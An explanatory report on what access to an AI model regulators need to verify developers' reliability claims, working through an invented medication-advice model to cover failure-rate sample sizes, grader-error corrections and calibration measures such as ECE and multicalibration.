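# What level of model access regulators need to verify reliability claims

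## Reliability claims and the kinds of access an auditor can have

A reliability claim is a statement by an AI developer about how often, or under what conditions, a model performs correctly. Some claims give an error rate, some rule out a particular mistake altogether, and others, called uncertainty claims, describe how well a model's expressed confidence matches its accuracy. An auditor is anyone outside the company who checks the claim, whether on a regulator's staff or from a third party. What the auditor can establish depends heavily on the access the developer provides, which can range from a login to the whole model and the company's files.

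Take an invented case, a model that answers questions about medication. Its developer claims that:

- (a) fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong;
- (b) answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time;
- (c) the model never recommends more than the maximum dose.

A health regulator could accept all this on the company's word. There are decent reasons not to.

### Reasons to check

In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a complaint against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate, but in independent testing on general-purpose content it was 53 percent accurate, about the same as random guessing. The company also said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying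 model had been trained to classify only academic writing. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, Workado made the 98 percent claim for all types of text, though the figure may have been closer to correct for academic essays. The FTC's final order bars the company from advertising how well its detectors work unless it already has competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

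Vaguer claims, such as that a product is "safe", also end up in court, though they are much harder to test than a figure like "98 percent". Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reported that the state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail. Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models.

A developer can honestly misjudge the reliability of its own system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that companies have a limited view of the risks their systems pose, and that the people judging whether a system is ready work for a firm that wants to ship it. Safety teams can therefore come under pressure to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. A careless company can also make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost, and customers can't tell the two apart. Brundage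 and colleagues are writing about safety and security claims, but their reasoning applies fairly well to error rates too. They also acknowledge that audits cost money, and cost more when greater certainty is required, so a regulator has to choose which claims are worth auditing.

A regulator cannot infer a model's reliability from its general ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A company can therefore sincerely cite rising test scores while selling a product that behaves erratically.

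### Four kinds of access

Much of the vocabulary in later work on AI audits comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. For the medication model, that means typing questions and reading the answers, much as a patient would.

Grey-box access adds limited internal information. A common example is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a token (a unit of text). The auditor might also see some activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer.

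With white-box access, an auditor can use the whole model, including its weights (the learned numbers that define it), its activations, and its gradients, which measure how a small change in the system would alter the result. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it further.

Outside-the-box access covers information about the model's development and deployment: training data, source code, documentation, the developer's internal test results, and details of how people use the product. Black-, grey- and white-box access are nested, so anyone with the weights can also run queries. Outside-the-box access is separate from all three. An auditor could have the medication model's weights without knowing how the developer tested it, or have every test record without being able to query the model.

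Casper and colleagues describe which techniques each kind of access allows. An "attack" here is an input, or a change to the model's internal state, designed to make the system fail.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running test sets; attacks by hand, by trial-and-error search, or borrowed from another model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
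| Attacks guided by the model's output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by gradients, alone or combined with other methods | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks on internal activations; study of the model's internal mechanisms | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Review of methods, data and source code; tests designed to complement the developer's own | No | No | No | No | Yes |

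The extra column is de facto white-box access, which lets auditors run any analysis on the model but not take a copy away.

Much of the table is about attacks, because Casper and colleagues were mainly worried about harmful behaviour that ordinary testing misses. But to check a reliability claim such as the 1-in-1,000 figure, a regulator mostly needs black-box access to run a test set, and the developer's records to learn what patients actually ask. Gradients would add little to this check, though they are far more useful for finding an unusual phrasing that produces an overdose.

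In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument has some merit for simple accuracy claims, since an auditor can find that a detector scores 53 percent without seeing its source code. It is much weaker for claims that a system never does something, and it fails completely for claims about what a developer did during testing.

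Other authors use the same words differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy that ends in three access levels, AL1 to AL3. It counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, and reserves "white-box" for fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. Casper and colleagues count no fine-tuning as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box several kinds of access that ordinary users may never get, such as the model's raw reasoning traces, versions saved partway through training, and a switch that turns off the safety filters.

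The gap is wider in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, which covers investigations after an incident. In this paper, grey-box access means access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool-call traces, but not its weights. White-box access includes the training data. The typical grey-box investigator is a business using someone else's model, and the typical black-box investigator is a regulator who arrives after the incident.

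A rule promising auditors "grey-box access" to the medication model would give them token probabilities under one definition and patients' conversations under the other, and those are evidence about different things. The rest of this report uses Casper and colleagues' definitions. All fine-tuning counts as white-box, while logs and training data count as outside-the-box. De facto white-box access also counts as white-box, because the auditor can use the weights without owning a copy. Extras such as a version with the filters off need to be named separately, since they amount to access to a different system from the one the public gets.

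### What each claim would take to verify

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation, by contrast, is any activity that measures or analyses a system. An auditor could evaluate the medication model extensively without verifying anything if the developer never committed to a definite statement. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a statement contains: the system, the behaviour in question, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. The list was written for robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change, but it suits reliability claims in general.

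Claim (a) gives a threshold but omits most of the other details a complete claim needs. A complete version might read: "This version of the assistant, with its filters switched on, answering questions that adult patients type in English, contradicts the official prescribing information in fewer than 1 answer in 1,000, as judged by two pharmacists." The users, inputs, settings and tools are the claim's operating conditions, and changing them changes the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence gathered under one kind of disturbance does not establish robustness under another, so a good score on blurred images does not show that a model can handle fog, and a good score on correctly spelled drug names may not hold when real patients misspell them.

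Once a claim is complete, the evidence it needs depends mostly on its logical form.

Claim (a) is that the failure rate is below 0.001, where the failure rate is the share of cases under the stated operating conditions in which the output is wrong by the stated criterion. Because this rate is an average, an auditor can't refute the claim with a single wrong answer or support it with right answers to hand-picked questions. To verify it, the auditor needs a sample that represents the operating conditions, is graded by the stated criterion, and is large enough that luck alone would be unlikely to produce the result.

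An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently a model performs on each task. Suppose two models each succeed on half of all attempts. One always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so a user can learn to work around its failures. The other has an even chance of success on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score. They run each task repeatedly, compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successes, and average the results over the tasks. The first model scores 1 and the second scores 0.

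Claim (b) is about calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If the model is calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right, or P(correct | confidence = 0.9) = 0.9. To verify this, an auditor collects those answers and counts how many were right. If the medication model prints its confidence beside each answer, black-box access is enough. If the developer computes confidence from log-probabilities that users never see, the auditor also needs those log-probabilities.

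The two claims also constrain each other, provided they cover the same questions and use the same definition of "wrong". If a tenth of the answers at 90% confidence are wrong, and fewer than one in 1,000 of all answers are wrong, then less than 1% of all answers can be at 90% confidence. An auditor who found the model reporting 90% confidence on a fifth of its answers would know, without grading any of them, that at least one claim was false.

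Coverage claims are similar, but they apply when a model gives a range or a list instead of a single answer. The developer claims that the range or list contains the true answer in, say, 95% of cases. The medication model, for example, might list the drugs that could interact with a prescription. An auditor would count how often the list includes the true answer. The auditor would also check how long the lists are, because a model could meet the target by listing every drug in the pharmacy.

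Claim (c), by contrast, is a worst-case claim about every possible question, so a single overdose refutes it. That overdose would barely change the average. A million answers could include 900 wrong ones, all of them dangerous doses, and claim (a) would still hold. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can still score well on average.

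Worst-case claims are hard to confirm. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Because queries can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none, verification would require an argument that covers all inputs. Understanding the model's internal computations might supply evidence for such an argument, though they describe doing this thoroughly at scale as an open challenge.

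Sometimes the developer can make the claim easier to verify by passing every answer through an ordinary program that looks up the drug in a table and blocks any dose above the maximum. The program would still have to work out the daily total from instructions like "two tablets every three hours." An auditor would need the source code to check this program directly, because black-box access doesn't separate the filter from the model behind it. If the developer can't use such a program, it is more honest to claim a very low error rate than to claim "never."

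Any of these claims can also include a promise that what was true at launch is still true. Owotogbe and colleagues note that evidence becomes outdated when the model, its data or its deployment conditions change, and Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. In the medical case, an unchanged model could become wrong because an agency lowered a maximum dose. Verifying stability means tying each result to a dated version and repeating the test after changes, so the auditor needs to know when changes happen.

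Finally, developers make claims about how they tested, such as "We used 20,000 questions the model had never seen in training, and pharmacists graded the answers." Workado's claim about blog posts and Wikipedia entries was of this type. Because these claims are about the past, putting more questions to the model won't settle them. Verifying them requires item-level records of every prompt, output, score and setting from the evaluation, and the "never seen" part also requires the training data. Auditors often get less. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An attestation like this gives the auditor another claim about the records instead of the records themselves. Drug regulators have long had to decide whether that is good enough, and some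 reanalyse patient-level data while others rely on company summaries.

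## Checking failure rates by querying the model

An auditor with black-box access can start checking claim (a), that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the medication model's answers are wrong, by asking the model questions and counting its mistakes. Deciding how many questions to ask and how far to trust the count is harder.

### How many questions to ask

Suppose the model gets a share *p* of its answers wrong, and the auditor asks *n* questions, drawing each one independently from the questions patients really ask. Each answer is right with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest *p* that could still plausibly produce a clean run. If "plausibly" means at least 5% of the time, that *p* solves

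(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 correct answers and no wrong ones, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, which is just enough to support claim (a). Supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take about 3 million correct answers and no wrong ones.

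If one answer is wrong, the auditor has to add the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

Now *p* ≈ 4.74/*n*, and claim (a) needs about 4,750 questions.

The auditor should fix the number of questions in advance. Suppose the auditor plans to ask 3,000, finds one mistake, and continues to 4,750 in the hope of finding no more. This gives the model a second chance to pass, so one that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

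Short tests also often reject good models. A model that fails 1 time in 2,000 is twice as good as claim (a) requires, but it has only a 22% chance of answering 3,000 queries without a failure. Larger tests that allow a few failures reject fewer good models while keeping the risk of passing a bad one at 5%.

| Wrong answers allowed | Questions needed for claim (a) | Chance that a model failing 1 time in 2,000 passes |
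|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

A developer with an honest claim therefore has a good reason to want a bigger test than the minimum.

### Claims too strong to test

In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft and other life-critical systems require. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testing a single copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

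Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program met the aviation standard, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

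The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This works well if the versions fail independently. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, they saw far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. The same objection applies to a developer who has three language models vote on every dose, perhaps more strongly if the models were trained on similar text.

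Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's prior belief with evidence. An observer with no prior opinion who sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of another *t* hours without one at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. So after 3,000 correct answers from the medication model, such an observer should still expect a roughly even chance of at least one mistake in the next 3,000.

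The observer can conclude more than this only by starting with a stronger belief, which needs its own evidence. A good track record provides only limited support. If a developer's last *n* products all met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successes would give 86% for the sixth product, and even this assumes that the sixth resembles the others.

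Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a tester can run ten a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion standard takes 16 days. A language model is closer to this exception than to a flight controller, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for patients and can send thousands of questions at once.

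In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worried that standards would leave out such numbers, and that engineers who merely followed the standards would miss chances to reduce risk.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. They were correcting readers of the 1993 work, who often took it to set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. Cheap computing had already made much longer tests feasible, and they thought the weak point had moved to the test equipment and the "oracle", which is whatever decides if an output is correct.

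For language models, judging whether answers are correct is also the main expense. If two pharmacists each spend a minute on every answer, 3,000 answers take 100 hours of work, which a regulator can afford. Three million answers take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years for one person working full-time. A regulator can therefore test a claimed failure rate of one in a million only with automated grading. Sampling won't work for much rarer failures, so an auditor would need other methods to estimate their rate, and some of those use the model's output probabilities.

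### When 3,000 answers are worth fewer

The rule of three assumes independent questions, drawn from real use. Actual test sets often aren't like that.

Suppose the 3,000 questions cover 300 drugs, with ten questions on each. A model that has learned a wrong fact about one drug may well get all ten of its questions wrong. In the extreme case, where the answers about each drug are always all right or all wrong, the auditor has effectively run only 300 tests. Finding no failures then supports a limit of 1%, ten times weaker than claim (a). A rough correction for milder cases is to divide the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the limit is 0.55%.

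*evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's 2024 finding that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as large as those evaluators typically report. Because a standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a threefold difference means that 3,000 answers provide only about as much information as 330 independent ones.

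Language models' answers are also partly random, so a patient who asks the same question twice may get the right dose once and the wrong dose the other time. The bound still holds if the auditor asks each question once, under the settings patients get, because the failure rate then includes this randomness. But an auditor who counts repeats as new evidence will overestimate how much the test shows. Asking 30 questions 100 times each also yields 3,000 answers, but they reveal very little about how the model would answer other questions.

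*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 paper from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the test questions are themselves a sample. Claim (a) concerns patients' questions in general, so the wider margin applies.

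Using data from 22 language models, NIST also fitted a statistical model to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic problems. Results on the table problems were fairly steady for each question but varied a lot between questions, so an auditor would learn more from new questions than from repeats. The logic problems showed the opposite pattern, so repeats would be more informative there.

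The most serious problem is a test set that doesn't resemble real use. Suppose the medication model gets 0.05% of routine questions wrong, but 2% of questions about children's doses. If children's doses make up 1% of the test set, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.07%

and the claim holds. If they make up 10% of what patients ask, the rate is

0.90 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 2% ≈ 0.25%

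and the claim is false by a factor of two and a half. The model is the same in both calculations, and more questions in the original proportions would only measure the wrong number more precisely. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about conventional software in 1993. They noted that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

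Current guidance covers most of these problems, at least in outline. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It builds on a NIST draft that was open for comment until 31 March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The network advises evaluators to calculate in advance how many questions they need, run several trials of each, report a margin of error, keep full logs, and match the conditions of real use as far as is practical.

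Some of the network's advice needs care in a reliability audit. Evaluators commonly adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, and the network tells them to do this on separate data from the final test, which prevents scores inflated by tuning to the test data. But patients don't tune prompts, so an auditor checking claim (a) should use patients' wording and the product's normal settings in the final test. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a regulator has to set the pass mark itself.

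### Errors in grading

Evaluators often use another language model as the grader because it is cheap. The grader also makes mistakes, but an auditor who knows its error rates can correct for them.

Suppose the grader catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of right ones. The auditor asks 10,000 questions, and the grader flags 100, or 1%. If *e* is the true error rate, the flags come from two sources:

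0.01 = 0.8*e* + 0.005(1 − *e*)

*e* = (0.01 − 0.005) / (0.8 − 0.005) ≈ 0.0063

Out of 10,000 answers, the grader flags 100, but 50 of those are false alarms. It also misses about 13 wrong answers. The model therefore gets about 63 answers wrong, or about 0.6%, rather than the 1% that the grader flags.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty from both the test and the smaller set of human-graded answers used to measure the grader. In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-graded ones, the corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did.

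Rare failures are much harder to measure. The same grader would flag 0.5% of a flawless model's answers and 0.58% of the answers from a model right at the limit of claim (a). To tell the two models apart, the auditor must know the grader's false-alarm rate to within about 0.04 of a percentage point. Measuring it that closely takes roughly 120,000 correct answers checked by people, which is 40 times the work of having people grade the original 3,000 answers.

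Lee and colleagues work out when an AI grader is worth using at all. They fix the number of human grades and compare two ways to spend them: measuring the AI grader, which then grades an unlimited number of answers, or grading the model's answers directly. If the grader is right with probability *q* on both right and wrong answers, and the human-graded set is large, the AI grader gives the tighter estimate when

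*e*(1 − *e*) ≥ *q*(1 − *q*) / (2*q* − 1)²

When errors are rare, this condition requires *e* to be larger than about 1 − *q*, meaning the grader must make mistakes less often than the model it grades. A 99% accurate grader is useful for a model that fails 5% of the time but not, by this measure, for one that fails 0.1% of the time. Lee and colleagues tried seven AI graders on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

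The grader's accuracy can also depend on whose answers it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader by *J*, the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, and a coin flip scores 0. On biology questions, one grader had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. The correction for grader errors divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies every inaccuracy, and the variance of the estimate grows with 1/*J*². When Fiedler corrected two models' scores with a single set of grader error rates, one comparison ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. A regulator therefore shouldn't accept a grader's accuracy on another model's answers as evidence of its accuracy on the model under review.

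Researchers disagree somewhat about which correction to use. The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, takes the AI grader's average score and adds the average gap between human and AI grades on a smaller sample. Lee and colleagues show that it gives wrong results when the human-graded sample has a different share of right answers from the test. Fiedler finds that a refined version works better when graders are poor. An auditor can mostly avoid both problems by having people grade a random sample of the audited model's own answers.

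But when failures are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them to test an AI grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. If the medication model fails 1 time in 1,000, a representative sample of 500 answers will probably contain no wrong answers, so the auditor can't use it to estimate how many the grader would catch. The auditor has to search for wrong answers or write some, and a grader may spot invented mistakes more easily than real ones.

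For claim (a), a sensible compromise is to use the AI grader as a screen and have pharmacists read everything it flags, which removes the false alarms. If the grader catches 80% of wrong answers, the auditor needs about 3,745 answers with no confirmed mistakes (roughly 3,000 divided by 0.8), and the pharmacists read about 19 flagged answers. If the auditor can only be sure that the grader catches 70%, the auditor needs about 4,280 answers.

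Two papers from 2026 show how to get formal guarantees from imperfect grading. *Noisy but Valid* presents a test that assumes the failure rate is above the limit until the evidence shows otherwise. This is the right assumption for a regulator because it limits the chance of certifying an unreliable model. The test uses a small human-graded set to estimate the grader's error rates, then adjusts the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

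In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the grader abstains when it is too uncertain, and the method caps the grader's error rate on the answers it does grade. This guarantee is weaker than it looks when failures are rare, because if a model is wrong 0.1% of the time, a grader that approves every answer has an error rate of only 0.1% but catches none of the failures. The answers a grader leaves ungraded are also likely to be the difficult ones, so people have to grade them instead of dropping them from the count.

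### The case for black-box audits

Cathy O'Neil audits algorithms at her own company. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she answered Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box audits one at a time.

Casper and colleagues object that querying a system doesn't let auditors examine its components separately and gives little help in fixing the problems it uncovers. O'Neil agrees on both points but considers neither a flaw, because an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, while finding where is the engineer's. Auditors who also did the repairs would have an incentive to find problems. Casper and colleagues also say that explanations based on queries alone are often unreliable. O'Neil replies that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense anyway.

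She is mostly right about failure-rate claims. Claim (a) is about the model's outputs, and a patient who receives the correct dose is no worse off if the model reached it by odd reasoning.

O'Neil's position is weaker on misleading results. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass a statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and that developers who know the test can change the outputs on test cases without fixing the flaw. O'Neil says she doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes, preferably on a whole battery of tests. That is fine if the questions are new to the developer, but questions the developer has seen are no longer a fair sample of real use, so passing them proves very little. Keeping the questions secret solves this without deeper access to the model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme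 that started in July 2026, takes a similar approach, testing models on unseen data in a closed environment, at first on image analysis.

Casper and colleagues say that black-box auditors have to rely on rules of thumb to choose relevant inputs, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. O'Neil replies that she instead uses all the historical data she can get to see how a system treated actual people. She gets the data from companies that cooperate or through regulators that insist on it.

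This is a good answer, but it relies on more than black-box access, because records of how a system treated people are outside-the-box information. O'Neil's practice is therefore evidence that an auditor can work without the weights but needs the developer's records. For the medication model, those records would show what patients asked and what the model replied, but someone would still have to decide whether the replies were right.

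### What the auditor still needs from the developer

Above all, the auditor needs to know what people ask. In the example about children's doses, if an auditor measured both failure rates perfectly but didn't know the mix of questions, they could say only that the overall rate was between 0.05% and 2%. Within that range, claim (a) could be comfortably true or wrong by a factor of 20. The developer could resolve this uncertainty by providing one number from its logs.

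An auditor gets the best evidence by putting a random sample of real questions to the model again and grading the answers. The auditor should choose the sample, for instance by picking conversation numbers at random, because a developer who chose it could leave out questions the model handles badly. Taking one question from each conversation also helps, since the model's answers to a patient's follow-up questions tend to be right or wrong together.

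Patients' questions are medical information, so the developer may have to remove names and other identifying details before sharing them. It should not correct spelling mistakes or fill in missing details, because these may cause the failures. If the developer can't release any questions, it can report how many fall into each category, and the auditor can write new ones in the same proportions. This is cheaper and more private, but it only corrects for differences that the categories capture. For example, a table of questions by drug wouldn't show that half the patients leave out their age.

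The auditor also needs the product's normal settings, including any standing instructions and filters, and some assurance that the tested model is the one in use. If the auditor relies on the developer's grader, the developer has to provide the grader's error rates on this model's answers and the human grades used to calculate them. The usage data needs a date, because a model that people mostly asked about painkillers at launch may be answering questions about insulin a year later.

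## Checking claims about confidence and coverage

Suppose an auditor tests claim (b), that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and pharmacists find that 340 of 400 such answers are right. That is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 89%. The claim fails because 90% lies outside this interval. A model that really was right 90% of the time would score 85% or lower in only about one in 1,000 such tests.

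Confirming the claim takes more answers. The developer should also state a tolerance, such as two percentage points, because no model is right exactly 90% of the time. Even if exactly 90% of the sample is right, the auditor needs about 865 sampled answers to narrow the 95% confidence interval to 88–92%.

### Expected calibration error

A developer may also claim that confidence matches accuracy at every level, and the usual summary of that is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

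ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total, acc(*b*) is the share of the group that is right, and conf(*b*) is its average confidence. For example:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 340 | 85% | 5 points |
| 70% | 350 | 252 | 72% | 2 points |
| 50% | 250 | 135 | 54% | 4 points |

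ECE = 0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.7 points

(With 273 wrong answers in 1,000, this model would also fail claim (a) spectacularly.)

A raw ECE is biased upward because it averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, and chance alone produces gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model's answers fall into ten groups of 100, each about 75% accurate, the measured accuracy of each group has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 points. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard errors, so the model's expected ECE is about 3.5 points, even though its true calibration error is zero.

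*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the bias can also differ between models, so comparing their raw scores can favour the worse-calibrated one. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) suggests reading the E in ECE as "estimated", since the number isn't really an expectation.

Statisticians have developed corrected versions of ECE that subtract an estimate of its bias. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends them for formal tests, because tests that use the uncorrected score reject well-calibrated models too often. The corrected score can be slightly negative, which is harmless. An auditor can also simulate a perfectly calibrated model on the same set of confidences and see how it scores. In the example with ten groups, it would score below about 5 points in 19 simulations out of 20, so a measured ECE of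 4 would not be evidence of a problem.

The score also depends on the number of groups. Splitting the same 1,000 answers into 20 groups raises the perfect model's expected score to 4.9 points. Putting them all in one group lets overconfidence on some answers cancel underconfidence on others. A developer who chooses the grouping after seeing the results can pick one that makes the model look better, so the auditor should set the grouping beforehand.

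ECE is also the wrong measure for claim (b), which is about a single confidence level. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 12 points for GPT-5.2, 12 for Gemini 3.1 and 13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, the gaps were 0.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5 for Claude and 12 for Gemini. A user relying on "very confident" answers would therefore find GPT-5.2's confidence much closer to its accuracy than Gemini's, even though the two models have the same average error.

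### What a good average can hide

Suppose the medication model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, 900 about adults and 100 about children. If 828 of the answers about adults (92%) and 72 of those about children are right, then 900 are right overall. Claim (b) holds on average, but it misleads a parent who trusts the 90%, because answers about children are right only 72% of the time.

Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that confidence match accuracy within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if medical questions are one of the groups, a user can trust the scores on average across medical questions, not just across all questions. The medication model would need narrower groups, such as children, pregnant patients and people with kidney disease.

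An auditor can compute ECE within each group and publish the worst, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) does. But the bias is much worse in small groups. If a group has only 100 answers, divided among ten confidence levels, a perfectly calibrated model that is 75% accurate would score about 11 points. The worst score among many groups therefore tends to come from the one with the unluckiest sample. The auditor needs a decent sample from every group that matters, which usually means sampling rare groups more heavily than they occur in real use. There may also be badly calibrated groups that nobody thought to list. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) looks for regions of poor calibration without fixing the groups in advance.

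Calibration can also vary over the course of a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied four models working as agents that could take up to 50 steps per task. Pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If a model is right 75% of the time and assigns 75% confidence to every answer, its true calibration error is zero, but a pharmacist can't use the score to decide which answers to check. A more useful model might assign 95% confidence to half its answers and 55% to the other half, and be right at those rates. Its overall accuracy and calibration error would be the same as the first model's.

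Two other measures distinguish these models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip, and the second scores 0.77. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It improves with both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The first model scores 0.188 and the second 0.148.

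A regulator shouldn't assume that newer models do better on such measures. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured a Brier score of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than Google's previous generation.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The medication model's 90% could come from several places, and the access an auditor needs to reproduce it depends on which.

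| Source | Method | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a percentage, or hedging words, with its answer | Black-box |
| Agreement | Ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers match | Black-box |
| Log-probabilities | Add the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Grey-box |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on activations to predict whether the answer is right | White-box |

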